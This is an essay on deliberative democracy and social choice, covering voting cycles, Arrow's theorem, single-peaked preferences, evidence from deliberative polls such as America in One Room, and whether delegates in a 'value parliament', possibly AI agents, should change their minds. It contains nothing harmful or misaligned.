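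Elster is largely sympathetic to the theory, but he thinks it relies too much on hope. People in groups can reinforce each other's biases. They can also drift toward whatever the majority seems to think, so he would trust a decision more if a minority opposed it than if it was unanimous. List makes a similar point with the theorem about accuracy. Discussion may make voters individually more reliable but less independent of each other. If two of the three voters in the earlier example follow the third, the majority is right 70% of the time instead of 78.4%. Discussion would then improve the majority's accuracy only if it raised the third voter's accuracy above 78.4%.

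According to Scudder (2015), Lynn Sanders (1997) and the political philosopher Iris Young both argued that a forum open only to rational argument favours the powerful, including white men, and excludes people who use emotional speech or rhetoric. Sanders argued that democrats should care more about testimony, in which people describe their lives and views in their own words without having to present them as common ground. Young also wanted room for greeting, rhetoric and storytelling. Deliberative democrats have largely accepted these additions. List's definition of substantive discussion, for example, allows for narratives and personal experiences.

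Sanders also worried that a fair discussion depends on people already regarding each other as equals, an attitude that discussion alone can't produce. A broader definition doesn't address this. Where the attitude is weak, discussion may even do harm by making it look as though everyone had a fair hearing.

### Reasons the losers could accept

Deliberative democrats also want to explain why people should go along with a decision they opposed. Habermas, whose work did much to revive the subject, holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion. Cohen similarly holds that a democratic decision is legitimate only if free and equal people could have reached it by reasoned agreement.

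Gutmann and Thompson turn the test into requirements for actual governments. Citizens and their representatives must justify the laws they impose on one another with principles that people looking for fair terms of cooperation could not reasonably reject. Their reasons must also be ones that the others can understand, which excludes appeals to private revelation. Discussion must end in a decision that binds everyone for some time but stays open to challenge.

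Their example is the American debate before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The debate fell well short of their ideal, and they think critics are probably right that no amount of deliberation would have prevented the war. But the government had given reasons, including the threat of weapons of mass destruction, so critics could later hold it to those reasons and show that they were wrong. Critics could not have done this if the government had relied on a show of hands.

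The political theorist Chantal Mouffe rejects the test. In her view, some political conflicts have no rational solution, and any supposed consensus on them is one side's temporary victory. She argues that people are fighting partly over what counts as a reasonable argument, so a rule that admits only reasonable arguments favors one side while appearing neutral. She wants democracy to turn enemies into adversaries, who keep fighting but accept each other's right to fight.

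Gutmann and Thompson concede more of this than one might expect. They don't think deliberation will usually produce agreement, and they say that even perfectly unselfish people in a society of plenty would be divided over abortion. What they ask is that opponents choose justifications that keep their differences as small as possible, so that they can still work together on related questions. Losers have a further reason to cooperate if they can reopen the decision later. (This helps less when the decision is irreversible, as a war is.)

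So deliberative democracy doesn't depend on consensus. Mouffe's complaint about reasonableness is harder to answer, because Gutmann and Thompson's standard relies on that idea. Suppose a woman believes that no human benefit could justify harming a river. She may find every reason the farmers give unacceptable. A deliberative democrat then has to let her veto the decision or declare her unreasonable. Declaring her unreasonable excludes her from the "everyone" who could accept the reasons for the decision, so that justification is no comfort to her.

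Elster thinks that such ultimate differences seldom matter, because time runs out first, often soonest on the most important questions, and people have to vote. Discussion can therefore supplement voting but never replace it. Przeworski complained that deliberative theorists liked to forget this. Elster also warns that a little discussion may be worse than none if it leads only some people to put the common good first. If the river's supporters moderated their demands after a sincere discussion while the farmers kept theirs, the supporters would do worse in the vote because they had listened.

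### Truces and shared principles

People who will never agree on an issue might still accept the terms on which they live together. John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), contrasted two ways of doing so. In the first, a modus vivendi, each side keeps to the terms because it can't currently do better, as two hostile states keep a treaty. His example is religious toleration in sixteenth-century Europe. Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion, and either would have suppressed the other if it had become powerful enough.

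In an overlapping consensus, people with different religions and philosophies accept the same political principles as morally right, each for reasons drawn from their own beliefs. A Catholic might support toleration because he believes forced faith is worthless to God, and an atheist because she values free thought. Neither would abandon toleration after gaining power. Rawls thought that a modus vivendi could develop into an overlapping consensus, as people who first kept the terms out of prudence came to value them.

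The bargain over the reserve is a modus vivendi, because it depends on how many seats each side holds and would change if those numbers changed. An overlapping consensus would require a principle that both sides accept for their own reasons, such as never doing anything to the land that later generations could not undo. The farmers might accept it because they want their grandchildren to farm there, and the conservationists because they want to protect the animals. A debate might help them discover the principle, but neither side would have to adopt the other's reasons, so an overlapping consensus is a less ambitious hope than unanimous agreement through discussion.

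Mouffe's complaint still applies, because Rawls looks for overlap only among doctrines he considers reasonable. Someone who thinks toleration is a sin lives under the same law as everyone else, but for that person the arrangement is still only a truce.

### A place for self-interest

Early deliberative theory set norms for participants' motives that few real assemblies would meet. The political theorist Robert Garner, in *Animal Rights and the Deliberative Turn in Democratic Theory* (2019), describes the standard norms as requiring participants to put self-interest aside and not to act strategically to get as much of a prior agenda as they can.

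*The Place of Self-Interest and the Role of Power in Deliberative Democracy* (Mansbridge, Bohman and colleagues, 2010) relaxed the first of these norms. Its nine authors include several prominent deliberative democrats, so the revision came from within the deliberative camp. Mansbridge and colleagues write that deliberation should clarify where people's interests conflict as well as help them find common interests. This makes sense for the dam, because if the farmers may speak only about the common good, nobody will learn what a dry July would cost them, and they will be tempted to disguise that cost as a concern for the common good. Mansbridge argues in *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation* that some conflicts can't be absorbed into a larger common good without being distorted.

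Deliberation can include self-interest if fairness constrains it and participants aim to avoid coercion, though no actual discussion is completely free of coercion. Mansbridge and colleagues count some kinds of negotiation as deliberation, including integrative and "fully cooperative" negotiation. In integrative negotiation, the parties look behind their demands for an arrangement that serves both, such as the two weeks in May. In fully cooperative negotiation, they can treat even a direct conflict of interest as a problem to solve together. Voting still has a place alongside these.

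By the definition used for the dam, exchanging offers is bargaining even when nobody makes a threat, so Mansbridge and colleagues draw the line elsewhere. Their line would exclude the farmers' threat to the neighbouring marsh. The quarry company's promise to the farmers is a harder case, because the farmers didn't have to threaten anyone to benefit from it. Whether they may use that advantage depends on what fairness requires, and people disagree about that too.

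### Voting cycles and the will of the people

The deliberative argument also assumes that a vote taken after deliberation will give a coherent result. William Riker, a political scientist who applied social choice theory to democratic ideals, doubted this in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) because of voting cycles like the one Newberry and Ord described for three moral theories.

Suppose that three equally large delegations must decide whether to open the dam's gates for two weeks, for six weeks, or not at all. The farmers want the gates shut. The anglers want the fish to breed but also want a full lake to fish in, so they like two weeks best and no opening least. The river's supporters want six weeks, but they believe a short opening would draw the fish upstream and leave them stranded, so if they can't have six weeks they would rather keep the gates shut.

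| Delegation | Ranking before discussion, best to worst | Ranking after discussion, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers | none, two weeks, six weeks | none, two weeks, six weeks |
| Anglers | two weeks, six weeks, none | two weeks, six weeks, none |
| River's supporters | six weeks, none, two weeks | six weeks, two weeks, none |

Before the discussion, the farmers and the river's supporters prefer no opening to two weeks. The farmers and the anglers prefer two weeks to six. But the anglers and the river's supporters prefer six weeks to no opening, so every option loses to another by two to one.

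Whoever sets the order of the votes can then choose the result, even though the delegates' preferences stay the same. If the delegates first vote between no opening and two weeks, and then between the winner and six weeks, six weeks wins. If they start with two weeks against six, no opening wins. If they start with six weeks against no opening, two weeks wins.

Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the difficulty. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options no rule can do all of the following: accept any combination of individual rankings, always produce a consistent collective ranking, respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options only by how individuals rank those two, and avoid giving one person the power to dictate. A later theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite concerns honest voting. Elster notes that the only voting methods under which people never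 gain by misstating their preferences are dictatorship and a lottery that gives each option a chance equal to its share of first choices. This lottery resembles the one that Newberry and Ord's imaginary delegates believe they are in.

Riker concluded that the "will of the people" is an incoherent idea, because the outcome of a vote may depend on the voting rule and the agenda as much as on what people want. He thought that voting, at best, lets people remove their rulers without violence. *The Reception of Social Choice Theory By Democratic Theory* (Mackie, 2006) describes a more optimistic response from one group of pluralists, who argued that frequent cycles are good for democracy. If no majority is secure, the losers of one vote have a chance of winning a later one. The farmers can take some consolation from this if the parliament meets again next spring, but not if this year's decision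 is permanent.

### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

Discussion can break a cycle without ending the disagreement. Suppose the river's supporters see records from similar rivers, where the fish returned safely after two weeks. They still want six weeks most, but two weeks is now their second choice. Two weeks then beats both no opening and six weeks by two delegations to one, although all three delegations have kept their favourites.

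Their preferences have become single-peaked. This means that the options can be placed along a line, here from the shortest opening to the longest, so that each voter has a favourite point and likes the options less as they get further from it in either direction. Before they saw the records, the river's supporters ranked both ends of the line above the middle. (No other order of the three options would have made everyone's rankings fit.)

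Duncan Black showed in 1948 that single-peaked preferences rule out majority cycles. With an odd number of voters, the winner is the favourite of the median voter, who has equally many voters on each side. In a vote between that favourite and any shorter opening, the median voter and everyone who wants an opening at least as long prefer the favourite, and together they make a majority. The same reasoning applies to any longer opening.

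Voters also no longer gain by exaggerating if the rule is to choose the median of the favourites they report. If voters who want a shorter opening than the median ask for an even shorter one, the median stays the same. They could move it only by claiming to want a longer opening than the median, which would move it further from what they want.

David Miller (1992) argued that discussion tends to produce single-peaked preferences. John Dryzek and List then attempted a general reconciliation in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy* (2003). On their reading, theorems like Arrow's identify the conditions under which a democratic decision can be meaningful, and discussion can help bring those conditions about. They see the theorems as a reason for democracies to deliberate rather than as proof that democracy is impossible.

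The reconciliation relies on a distinction in *Two Concepts of Agreement* (List, 2002) between substantive agreement, which is agreement on the answer, and meta-level agreement, which is agreement on what the question is about. Discussion is supposed to produce meta-level agreement in three steps. People first identify a common issue, such as how to divide water between crops and fish. They then agree on where each option lies on a line between those two uses. Finally, each person picks a favourite point on the line and ranks the other options by how close they are to it.

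Each step might fail. In a 2004 comment on Dryzek and List, Jonathan Aldred pointed out that naming a common issue is not enough. Hair colour, for example, has no natural order, and even with hair length, which has one, a person might like very short and very long hair but nothing in between.

Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, accept that the three steps would work together but argue that they require far too much agreement. People at the least productive end of the line need some other value to appeal to, such as fairness. So everyone has to agree that productivity and fairness are the two values at stake, and that a policy with more of one always has less of the other. Everyone must also agree about what each policy will do. A person who thinks that some policy is both fairer and more productive doesn't fit on the line, and neither does someone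 who thinks that the real issue is whether the dam stands on sacred ground. Ottonelli and Porello conclude that this agreement might be even more demanding than agreement on which policy to choose.

That may be too pessimistic, because preferences don't have to be perfectly single-peaked. List cites a weaker condition from Amartya Sen, who showed that cycles can't occur if, among any three options, there is one that nobody ranks first, or nobody ranks second, or nobody ranks last. After the discussion about the fish, no delegation ranks two weeks last, and that is enough. Nobody has to name two opposing values. Riker himself accepted that a common view of the issue would prevent cycles, though he expected discussion to achieve it only on minor questions. (Some evidence from organised discussions among citizens supports the general idea.)

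List also reports that cycles are improbable in large electorates unless opinion is divided very evenly among the possible rankings. Even a slight tilt towards suitable rankings makes the chance of a cycle shrink to zero as the number of voters grows. This is reassuring for democracy, but it partly weakens Dryzek and List's case for discussion, which is less needed to prevent cycles if they are already rare. A value parliament made up of a few solid blocs can't rely on this result, because it applies to many people whose rankings vary independently, and three blocs of equal size can fall into a cycle as easily as three people can.

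The cure also combines poorly with bargaining. A wide agenda gave the delegates more to trade, but packages that settle water, roads and schools at once can rarely be arranged along a single line.

List proved an impossibility theorem for discussion too. He treats a discussion as a function from everyone's rankings beforehand to everyone's rankings afterwards. It should accept any starting rankings, return consistent ones, preserve unanimous agreement and not always disregard what a person thought at the outset. People's later ranking of any two options should also depend only on how everyone ranked those two before. With more than two options, the only discussion that satisfies all these conditions is one in which nobody ever changes their mind. List suspects that the last condition is too strict. The anglers might well learn something about two weeks from hearing what the farmers think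 of six. But if people can be influenced in that way, others may gain by misreporting what they think.

### When the debaters are not the citizens

These theorists had citizens and elected representatives in mind. In a value parliament, the arguments may go to a hired advocate or a piece of software instead of to the people the decision binds.

The case for correcting mistakes applies to such delegates with little change. The records about the fish are equally good evidence whoever reads them, and whether there is a cycle depends only on the delegates' votes. Garner notes that some deliberative democrats, such as David Estlund, put the quality of decisions first. Their position also applies fairly well to delegates. Others, such as Gerald Gaus, care most about deliberation's intrinsic value, including how it educates people and brings them closer to political equality, but a farmer learns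 nothing from a debate that only her delegate attended. Elster would be less troubled by this, because he regards education as a by-product of politics that people get only when they take part for some other purpose, such as winning the vote.

Adaptive preferences are harder to deal with. If the people downstream gave up on a clean river decades ago, their delegate will faithfully report that they don't want one. Another delegate can point out why they stopped wanting it, but their own delegate can't tell from deliberation alone what they would want if a clean river were on offer, so somebody has to ask them.

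The argument that public deliberation puts pressure on unjust preferences applies only partly to delegates. Delegates for cruelty would still have to look for a reason that others might share. The other part of the argument, that people come to care about the common good by speaking for it, is a claim about human psychology and may be false of software. Even if it were true of software, the delegate would change but its principals would not, and after the next count they could send a new delegate with the old demand.

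Deliberation among delegates might be less unequal than deliberation among citizens. Elster feared that a politics of discussion would favour people with time to spare, but a woman with two jobs could have a delegate as tireless as anyone's. The delegate might also put her case in the style that other delegates respect. Sanders would presumably object that turning a person's testimony into a polished argument can remove what the others needed to hear.

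Legitimacy is the hardest premise to transfer. Gutmann and Thompson expect representatives to give reasons to one another, but representatives also owe the citizens bound by the decision reasons they can understand. A farm delegate who accepts an argument for opening the gates has not shown that farmers could accept it. The farmers need to see the argument and have a way to contest the decision. Reasons that only the delegates can follow would not make the decision legitimate, even if every delegate found them convincing.

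## What discussion does to people's views

Deliberative democrats expect discussion to leave people better informed and more willing to see an opponent's point. Elster feared that it would also make them drift toward the majority. Researchers can test both predictions by asking people the same questions before and after they discuss an issue. The results depend heavily on who takes part and how the organisers run the discussion.

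### A weekend in Dallas

Much of the evidence comes from deliberative polls, in which organisers survey a random sample of the public, bring the participants together for a weekend, and survey them again at the end. Participants read briefings that argue for and against each proposal, talk in small groups with a moderator, and question experts who disagree with one another. They don't have to reach a joint decision, and they answer the final survey in confidence, which reduces the pressure to go along with the group.

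Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe a national poll of this kind called America in One Room. It brought 526 registered American voters to Dallas in September 2019, shortly before the presidential primaries. They discussed 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, in groups of about 13 that stayed together all weekend. An advisory committee whose members held differing views had checked the participants' briefings for balance and accuracy. A control group of 844 people answered essentially the same questionnaires at about the same times, without briefings or discussions.

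Participants rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The two parties began far apart on 26 of the 47 proposals. On each of these, at least 15% of each party gave the most extreme rating, 0 in one party and 10 in the other, and most of the other members who took a side leaned the same way as the rest of their party. After the weekend, the parties' average ratings were significantly closer on 20 of the 26 (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024, *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*). Republicans shifted by up to 40 percentage points on the most hardline immigration proposals, and Democrats shifted by up to 40 on the most ambitious plans for redistribution. The control group hardly changed.

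Without the control group, the result would be much weaker. A person who answers 0 can only move up, so careless or wavering answers would make the extremes look milder the second time even if nobody had discussed anything. The controls had the same opportunity to waver and mostly didn't. (They had only agreed to fill in questionnaires, though, and people willing to give up a weekend for politics may be unusually open to argument.)

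Published counts of the proposals on which the parties converged vary, partly because depolarisation has more than one definition. Stanford News (2021) gave 22 out of 26, with 19 of the movements significant, while *Deliberation Can Save Democracy*, an essay by the polling team in Persuasion, claims significant depolarisation on all 26. In their 2021 article, Fishkin and colleagues also counted a proposal as depolarised if both parties ended up on the same side of the midpoint, even if they were then further apart. The figure of 20 counts only proposals on which the parties' averages moved closer, and is safer to rely on.

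By the end, the Dallas participants' policy preferences had changed, and they knew more and disliked the other party much less. According to Stanford News, attitudes shifted as people learned how a proposal would affect others in the room, and Larry Diamond, one of the researchers, thought they had developed empathy. These shifts could involve a change in beliefs or in values, and a rating from 0 to 10 can't distinguish between the two. A man who learns what a deportation rule would do to the woman across the table has corrected a belief about the rule's effects. If he also starts to care about people in her position, his values have changed.

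It is also not obvious that discussion changed participants' views, since they received a good deal of information too. But Fishkin and his co-authors cite earlier polls that separated the two, in which people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all. They also warn that information alone can make partisans hold their views more firmly.

### Ten months later

Fishkin and colleagues surveyed both groups again in July 2020, during a bitter presidential campaign. To track how views shifted overall, they averaged each participant's ratings on the 26 polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

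| Issue area | Before the weekend | End of the weekend | July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

The weekend of discussion moved people to the left in four areas and to the right on the economy, so the format doesn't seem to favour one side on every subject. But most of the movement had gone by July. On immigration, less than a third of the shift remained. Health care was the exception, with almost all of a small shift remaining. When the researchers compared the participants with the control group over the same ten months, there appeared to be no lasting effect on policy views.

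Fishkin and his co-authors don't think this matters for a public consultation. A deliberative poll is meant to find out what people think when the arguments are fresh, and a government can act on that answer even if participants later forget the reasons for it. They concede it is a problem for anyone who hopes discussion will make a whole society more deliberative.

The defence works if people's views reverted because they forgot what they had learned. But some of the original change may have come from spending three days with likeable strangers, in which case the July answers might be the more considered ones. The figures fit both explanations. Which one is right would matter a great deal in a value parliament, because a decision made in September would still bind people who had returned to their old opinions by July.

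A year after the weekend, however, the participants differed significantly from the control group in how they intended to vote and in how they actually voted. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to greater political engagement. In the essay for Persuasion, the team goes further and says that participants voted "overwhelmingly according to their post-deliberation policy preferences". This is hard to reconcile with the July figures. The surveys closest to the election didn't repeat the policy questions, so nobody knows what the participants thought about immigration or taxes when they voted. Perhaps the weekend changed which issues they voted on, or how closely they matched a candidate to their opinions, more than it changed the opinions themselves.

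The team has since run similar polls and reports that the depolarisation recurred when people discussed climate change and democratic reform. It also reports that a 2021 event, America in One Room: Climate and Energy, affected participants' votes in the midterm elections a year later. At a more recent event, 175 registered Pennsylvania voters considered 65 proposals over a weekend in Philadelphia. The announcement, Stanford CDDRL's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides, Reduce Polarization*, describes a comparison of participants' answers before and after. This can show that their answers changed, but a control group is needed to rule out other causes, such as the news or the variation that occurs when people answer the same questions twice. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, a further article by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues on the Dallas team, examines whether automated deliberation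 could have similar effects on voting among far more people than can attend in person.

### Disagreeing along the same line

Dryzek and List hoped that discussion would prevent voting cycles by making preferences single-peaked, so that everyone's rankings fit the same left-to-right ordering of the options. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested this on nine deliberative polls in which participants had ranked three or more options. The polls covered thirteen issues, from electricity supply in Texas to the future of the British monarchy.

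In a large group somebody will always have an odd ranking, so the researchers measured how close each group came to fitting on one line. They found the line that fitted the most people and recorded the proportion it fitted. A score of 1 means that everyone's ranking is single-peaked on that line. With four options, the score can't fall below a third if nobody ranks two options equally, because 8 of the 24 possible rankings are single-peaked on any given line.

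One of the Texas polls, run for the utility company CPL, shows how the measure works. Participants ranked four ways of meeting electricity demand. The percentages include only participants who had a first choice.

| Option | First choice before discussion | First choice after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Wind or solar plants | 68% | 16% |
| Conservation | 11% | 47% |
| Fossil fuel plants | 11% | 30% |
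| Buying electricity from elsewhere | 10% | 8% |

These people agreed less about their favourite option after the discussion, but the share who fitted the best line rose from 39%, barely more than the minimum of a third, to 52%. The best line also changed. Afterwards it ran from wind and solar to conservation, then fossil fuels, then buying electricity from elsewhere, which looks a bit like an order from greenest to least green. The majority's choice moved from wind and solar to conservation.

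Across the thirteen issues, the score rose by 0.101 on average. The largest rise, from 0.515 to 0.803, came in New Haven, Connecticut, on whether towns should share property tax revenue. The options there ranged from full local control to a state requirement to share, so they had an obvious order. Agreement on a favourite increased on only four of the thirteen issues and fell slightly on average. On these issues, discussion did roughly what Dryzek and List had hoped, since people came closer to a shared understanding of the choice without agreeing more on an answer.

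It did so only on issues that had received little or moderate public attention. On the three that people had already heard a lot about (the British monarchy, Australia's referendum on becoming a republic, and New Haven's airport), the average change was −0.006. Riker had predicted that discussion would produce a common view only on minor questions. List and colleagues reply that an issue can be important without being prominent, and that people have usually discussed prominent issues informally already, which leaves less for a weekend of organised discussion to add. The starting scores on those three issues were higher, which fits this explanation. But a value parliament would often discuss disputes that have been prominent for decades, and on the most similar issues in the data, organised discussion added nothing overall.

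Participants' rankings would also become more single-peaked without much thought if, as Aldred suggested, they simply copied a ready-made ranking from politicians they liked. List and colleagues looked for signs of learning. On the ten issues with usable quizzes, the average share of factual questions that participants answered correctly rose by 22 percentage points. The researchers then split each group by how much its members knew at the end. The single-peakedness score rose by 0.147 among the better informed and by only 0.052 among the rest. On the three prominent issues, it rose by 0.081 among the better informed and fell by 0.106 among the rest, which explains why the overall figure for those issues barely moved.

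This counts against pure copying, although people who finish a weekend knowing a lot may differ in other ways from people who don't. An experiment inside the New Haven poll also gives some evidence that the change didn't come from the reading beforehand. Half the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed tax sharing first. In each group, most or all of the rise on tax sharing came in the interval when that group was discussing it.

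The scores don't show why a person's ranking fits the line. Two people may rank wind, conservation and fossil fuels in the same order, one because of the climate and the other because of the air in her town. The measure counts both as fitting, which is enough to prevent a cycle but is much less than the shared understanding Ottonelli and Porello had in mind.

### Two reactors and a steady total

In 2017 the panel in a South Korean deliberative poll considered whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports the results and uses them as a benchmark for AI agents built to simulate the panel. Among panellists who took a side, 57.0% initially wanted to resume construction. The share was 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after a three-day session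 of group discussion, expert presentations and questions. The panel recommended resuming construction.

Panellists may have changed their minds during the three days of discussion even if the overall split stayed the same, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose 500 panellists took a side and 296 of them (59.2%) favoured resuming. If 80 of those 296 came to oppose the reactors and 80 opponents came to support them, support would still be 59.2%, although nearly a third of the 500 had switched.

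Percentages calculated "among those who took a side" can also hide movement. In a hypothetical panel of 500, only 300 people have an opinion at first, with 171 for resuming and 129 against. By the end everyone has an opinion, and the split is 296 to 204. The percentage for resuming has risen only from 57.0 to 59.2, although 200 people have made up their minds. Others may have kept their position but found better reasons for it, which a deliberative democrat would also want to know.

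Choosing between these possibilities would require following each panellist from one survey to the next. The committee that ran the poll released individual records only for the first survey, so Jang and colleagues could compare only totals. Totals can hide movements in opposite directions. In Dallas, participants who started out conservative tended to move left and those who started out liberal tended to move right, so the average for all 26 proposals fell by only 0.27 on a ten-point scale, even though the gap between the parties narrowed on most of them.

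The Korean figures are also some evidence against the claim that information alone changes little, since nearly all the net movement came after the information stage and before the three-day session. One panel on one question can't overturn the earlier findings, and individual changes might follow a different pattern, but the result is a reason for caution about how much change to attribute to discussion. Nor can we tell from the totals why views changed. A panellist might have learned something about reactor safety, or changed her mind about how much risk one generation may leave to the next.

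### When everyone in the room already agrees

Discussion can also push people apart. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) brought together 63 citizens from two Colorado cities, predominantly liberal Boulder and predominantly conservative Colorado Springs. They discussed global warming, affirmative action, and civil unions for same-sex couples in groups made up only of people from their own city.

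The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Psychologists call this group polarisation, in which like-minded people tend to hold more extreme versions of their original views after talking to each other. The working paper of the same title by Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie adds that members of a group became more alike, so the discussions reduced the variety of opinion within each city and widened the division between the two.

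A simple explanation is that most of the arguments made in such a room favour one side. If five of six people favour a carbon tax, each for a different reason, then each of the five has five reasons after the discussion instead of one. Each person may be responding sensibly to the arguments she hears, but those arguments are a skewed sample of the ones that could be made. People may also want to be seen as good members of the group, or grow more confident when nobody contradicts them. These social influences are closer to what Elster feared, because they would work just as well if nobody gave any reasons.

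America in One Room did almost everything differently from the Colorado groups. Organisers assigned a national sample to groups at random, so Republicans and Democrats sat at the same table and heard objections from people who believed them. Moderators ran the discussions. Briefings gave the strongest arguments for and against each proposal, and the plenary sessions included experts who disagreed, so participants could hear both sides even if their group lacked a good advocate for one of them. The Colorado groups had no such protection.

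The two results are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that different kinds of discussion have different effects. Comparing them can't show which protection matters most, because the designs differ in several ways at once, including the length of the event, and the effect of mixed tables can't be separated from that of moderators or briefings. Mixed membership may account for most of the difference, with the other features adding little, but a mixed group might also simply argue if it had no moderator.

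The Colorado result suggests that meetings outside the main chamber could polarize a value parliament. Delegates with similar values are likely to meet separately to plan their strategy, as real parties do. If they behave like the people in Boulder and Colorado Springs, the groups will enter the general debate further apart than when the delegates were appointed, even though their principals' views haven't changed.

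### An AI that drafts the common ground

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system that uses a language model to do part of a mediator's job. Participants wrote down their opinions on a political or social question, and the system drafted a statement that the group might endorse. The participants then criticised the draft, and the system revised it. In a series of studies with more than 5,000 people, participants preferred the system's statements to those that human mediators had written, and their positions often moved closer together.

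Unlike the participants in Dallas, these people responded to a text that the Habermas Machine had composed from everyone's opinions, and they didn't need to meet anyone who held the opposite view. The machine was also designed to produce a group statement, which deliberative polls avoid asking for because people may bend their views to reach one.

When people endorse a position more or less strongly, their preference has changed, and this may be because they learned something from the summary. But a good drafter can also raise support by choosing words that each side interprets differently. Farmers and conservationists could both sign a statement that the dam should serve the valley's crops and its wildlife, without either group changing a belief or a value. They would disagree again as soon as somebody had to decide when to open the gates. Language models have improved greatly since 2024,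 so the study probably understates how well an AI system could now draft such a statement. Better drafting doesn't remove the ambiguity and might make it harder to spot.

Habermolt takes people further out of the process by having AI agents debate for absent users. Convergence among the agents can't be evidence that discussion has changed a user's mind unless the user reads the result and revises her own view.

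### Did anyone's values change?

The Texas polls come closest to measuring values, because three of them asked participants to rank broad goals as well as policies. In the CPL poll, the number of people who put environmental quality first rose from 29 to 73 after discussion. First choices for using renewable resources fell from 94 to 58, and first choices for jobs fell from 41 to 19. In the poll for another utility, WTU, first choices for meeting everyone's basic electricity needs fell from 93 to 60, while first choices for securing an adequate supply rose from 34 to 76.

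These people may have changed which goals they supported over a weekend without changing what they valued, because most of the goals on the list are partly means to something else. People who wanted renewable energy in order to protect the environment might have learned that conservation protects it too, and moved their support from renewable energy to protecting the environment. The fall in support for basic needs is harder to explain this way, but somebody who learned that the region might run short of power could reasonably conclude that an adequate supply was the best way to meet everyone's needs.

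The same ambiguity affects the other studies. Participants rated proposals in America in One Room, chose between two options in the Korean poll, and gave their positions on three political issues in the Colorado experiment. Like the utilities in the bargaining formula, these answers mix values with expectations. So there is fairly strong evidence that discussion changes policy preferences, and the quizzes give good evidence that it improves factual knowledge, but whether it also changes values is mostly unknown.

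This ignorance matters most for deep moral disagreements. Gutmann and Thompson expected people to remain divided over abortion however well they deliberated, and these results don't contradict them. Same-sex civil unions were among the most plainly moral questions in these experiments. The liberal and conservative groups moved apart on them, but they never talked to each other. A mixed group might have converged, or its members might have understood each other better and still disagreed. The shifts on immigration in Dallas show that people can move a long way on a bitterly divisive policy. They could have done so without changing their values, if each side had been wrong about what the proposals would do.

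A better test would state the facts in the question. Before and after a debate about the dam, researchers could ask a person how much of the harvest she would give up if opening the gates were certain to save the fish. If her answer rose from nothing to a tenth of the crop, new information about spawning could not explain the change, because she had already been told to assume that opening the gates would work. Researchers would need to ask her again a year later. In the Dallas follow-up, most shifts in policy views faded within ten months, but a change in values might last longer than a fact learned from a briefing, or it might disappear as soon as she went home to people who had never shared her new values.

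## When a delegate may change its mind

Discussion can change what people say they want, and it might change a delegate's mind too. But a delegate votes on behalf of others, so if it acts on a change of mind, the people it speaks for may be left with nobody defending their view. Whether it should be allowed to do so depends partly on whether it represents a moral theory, as Newberry and Ord's delegates do, or people, as delegates in a value parliament do.

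### Can a theory be persuaded?

A theory is a fixed set of claims, so in a moral parliament a good argument should change how many seats each theory gets, not what its delegates believe. Suppose a person gives utilitarianism 60 seats and Kantianism 40. She then hears a good argument for Kantianism and shifts ten points of credence to it, so her next parliament has 50 delegates for each theory. She would be counting the argument twice if it also converted ten of the remaining utilitarian delegates, which would give the Kantian side 60 votes.

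That is a good reason to keep theory delegates loyal, but they can still learn a lot. Utilitarianism requires people to maximise welfare but doesn't specify which creatures have it, so its delegate needs information from outside the theory. A delegate can also discover something that its theory already implied. A delegate for the view that all people matter equally may vote for years without considering people who aren't born yet, then realise that the view covers them too and vote differently, even though the theory's claims haven't changed.

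It can be hard to tell when a delegate has left its theory. Newberry and Ord describe a person who is 90% confident in utilitarianism but splits that confidence equally among ten varieties of it. If all ten agree about the choice at hand, it makes no difference whether 90 delegates represent utilitarianism as a whole or nine represent each variety. But it matters when the varieties disagree and delegates can change their minds. A delegate that moves from one variety to another still represents utilitarianism, but no longer represents the variety it was assigned.

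Some moral views even require an open mind. For example, if someone believes the right act is whatever a wise person would choose after hearing every side, a delegate must listen to the other delegates to represent that view faithfully.

### Burke, Pitkin and the representative's judgment

Many people would change their opinions if they heard a good enough argument. Suppose a farmer who puts livelihoods first would be persuaded by a sound argument for protecting the river. A delegate that can't be persuaded by it may misrepresent her, because it defends an opinion she would have dropped. Whether the delegate may change its mind depends on whether she sent it to defend the opinion she holds now or to reason as she would.

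Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* (1774) is the classic argument for trusting a representative's judgment. Bristol had just elected him to the British Parliament alongside Henry Cruger, who apparently thought voters' instructions should bind their members. Burke told the voters that a representative owes them hard work, close attention to their wishes and a constant preference for their interests over his own. But he also owes them his own judgment, and betrays them if he gives it up to follow their opinion. Burke saw no sense in deciding a question before discussing it, or in leaving the decision to people three hundred miles from those who hear the arguments.

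Burke also had experience representing a particular interest, since New York's assembly had elected him in 1770 as the colony's agent at the British court. But he denied that Parliament was "a congress of ambassadors from different and hostile interests", and described it as the deliberative assembly of one nation with one interest. A value parliament looks much more like the congress, because its delegates represent principals who want different things and may have no common interest to discover.

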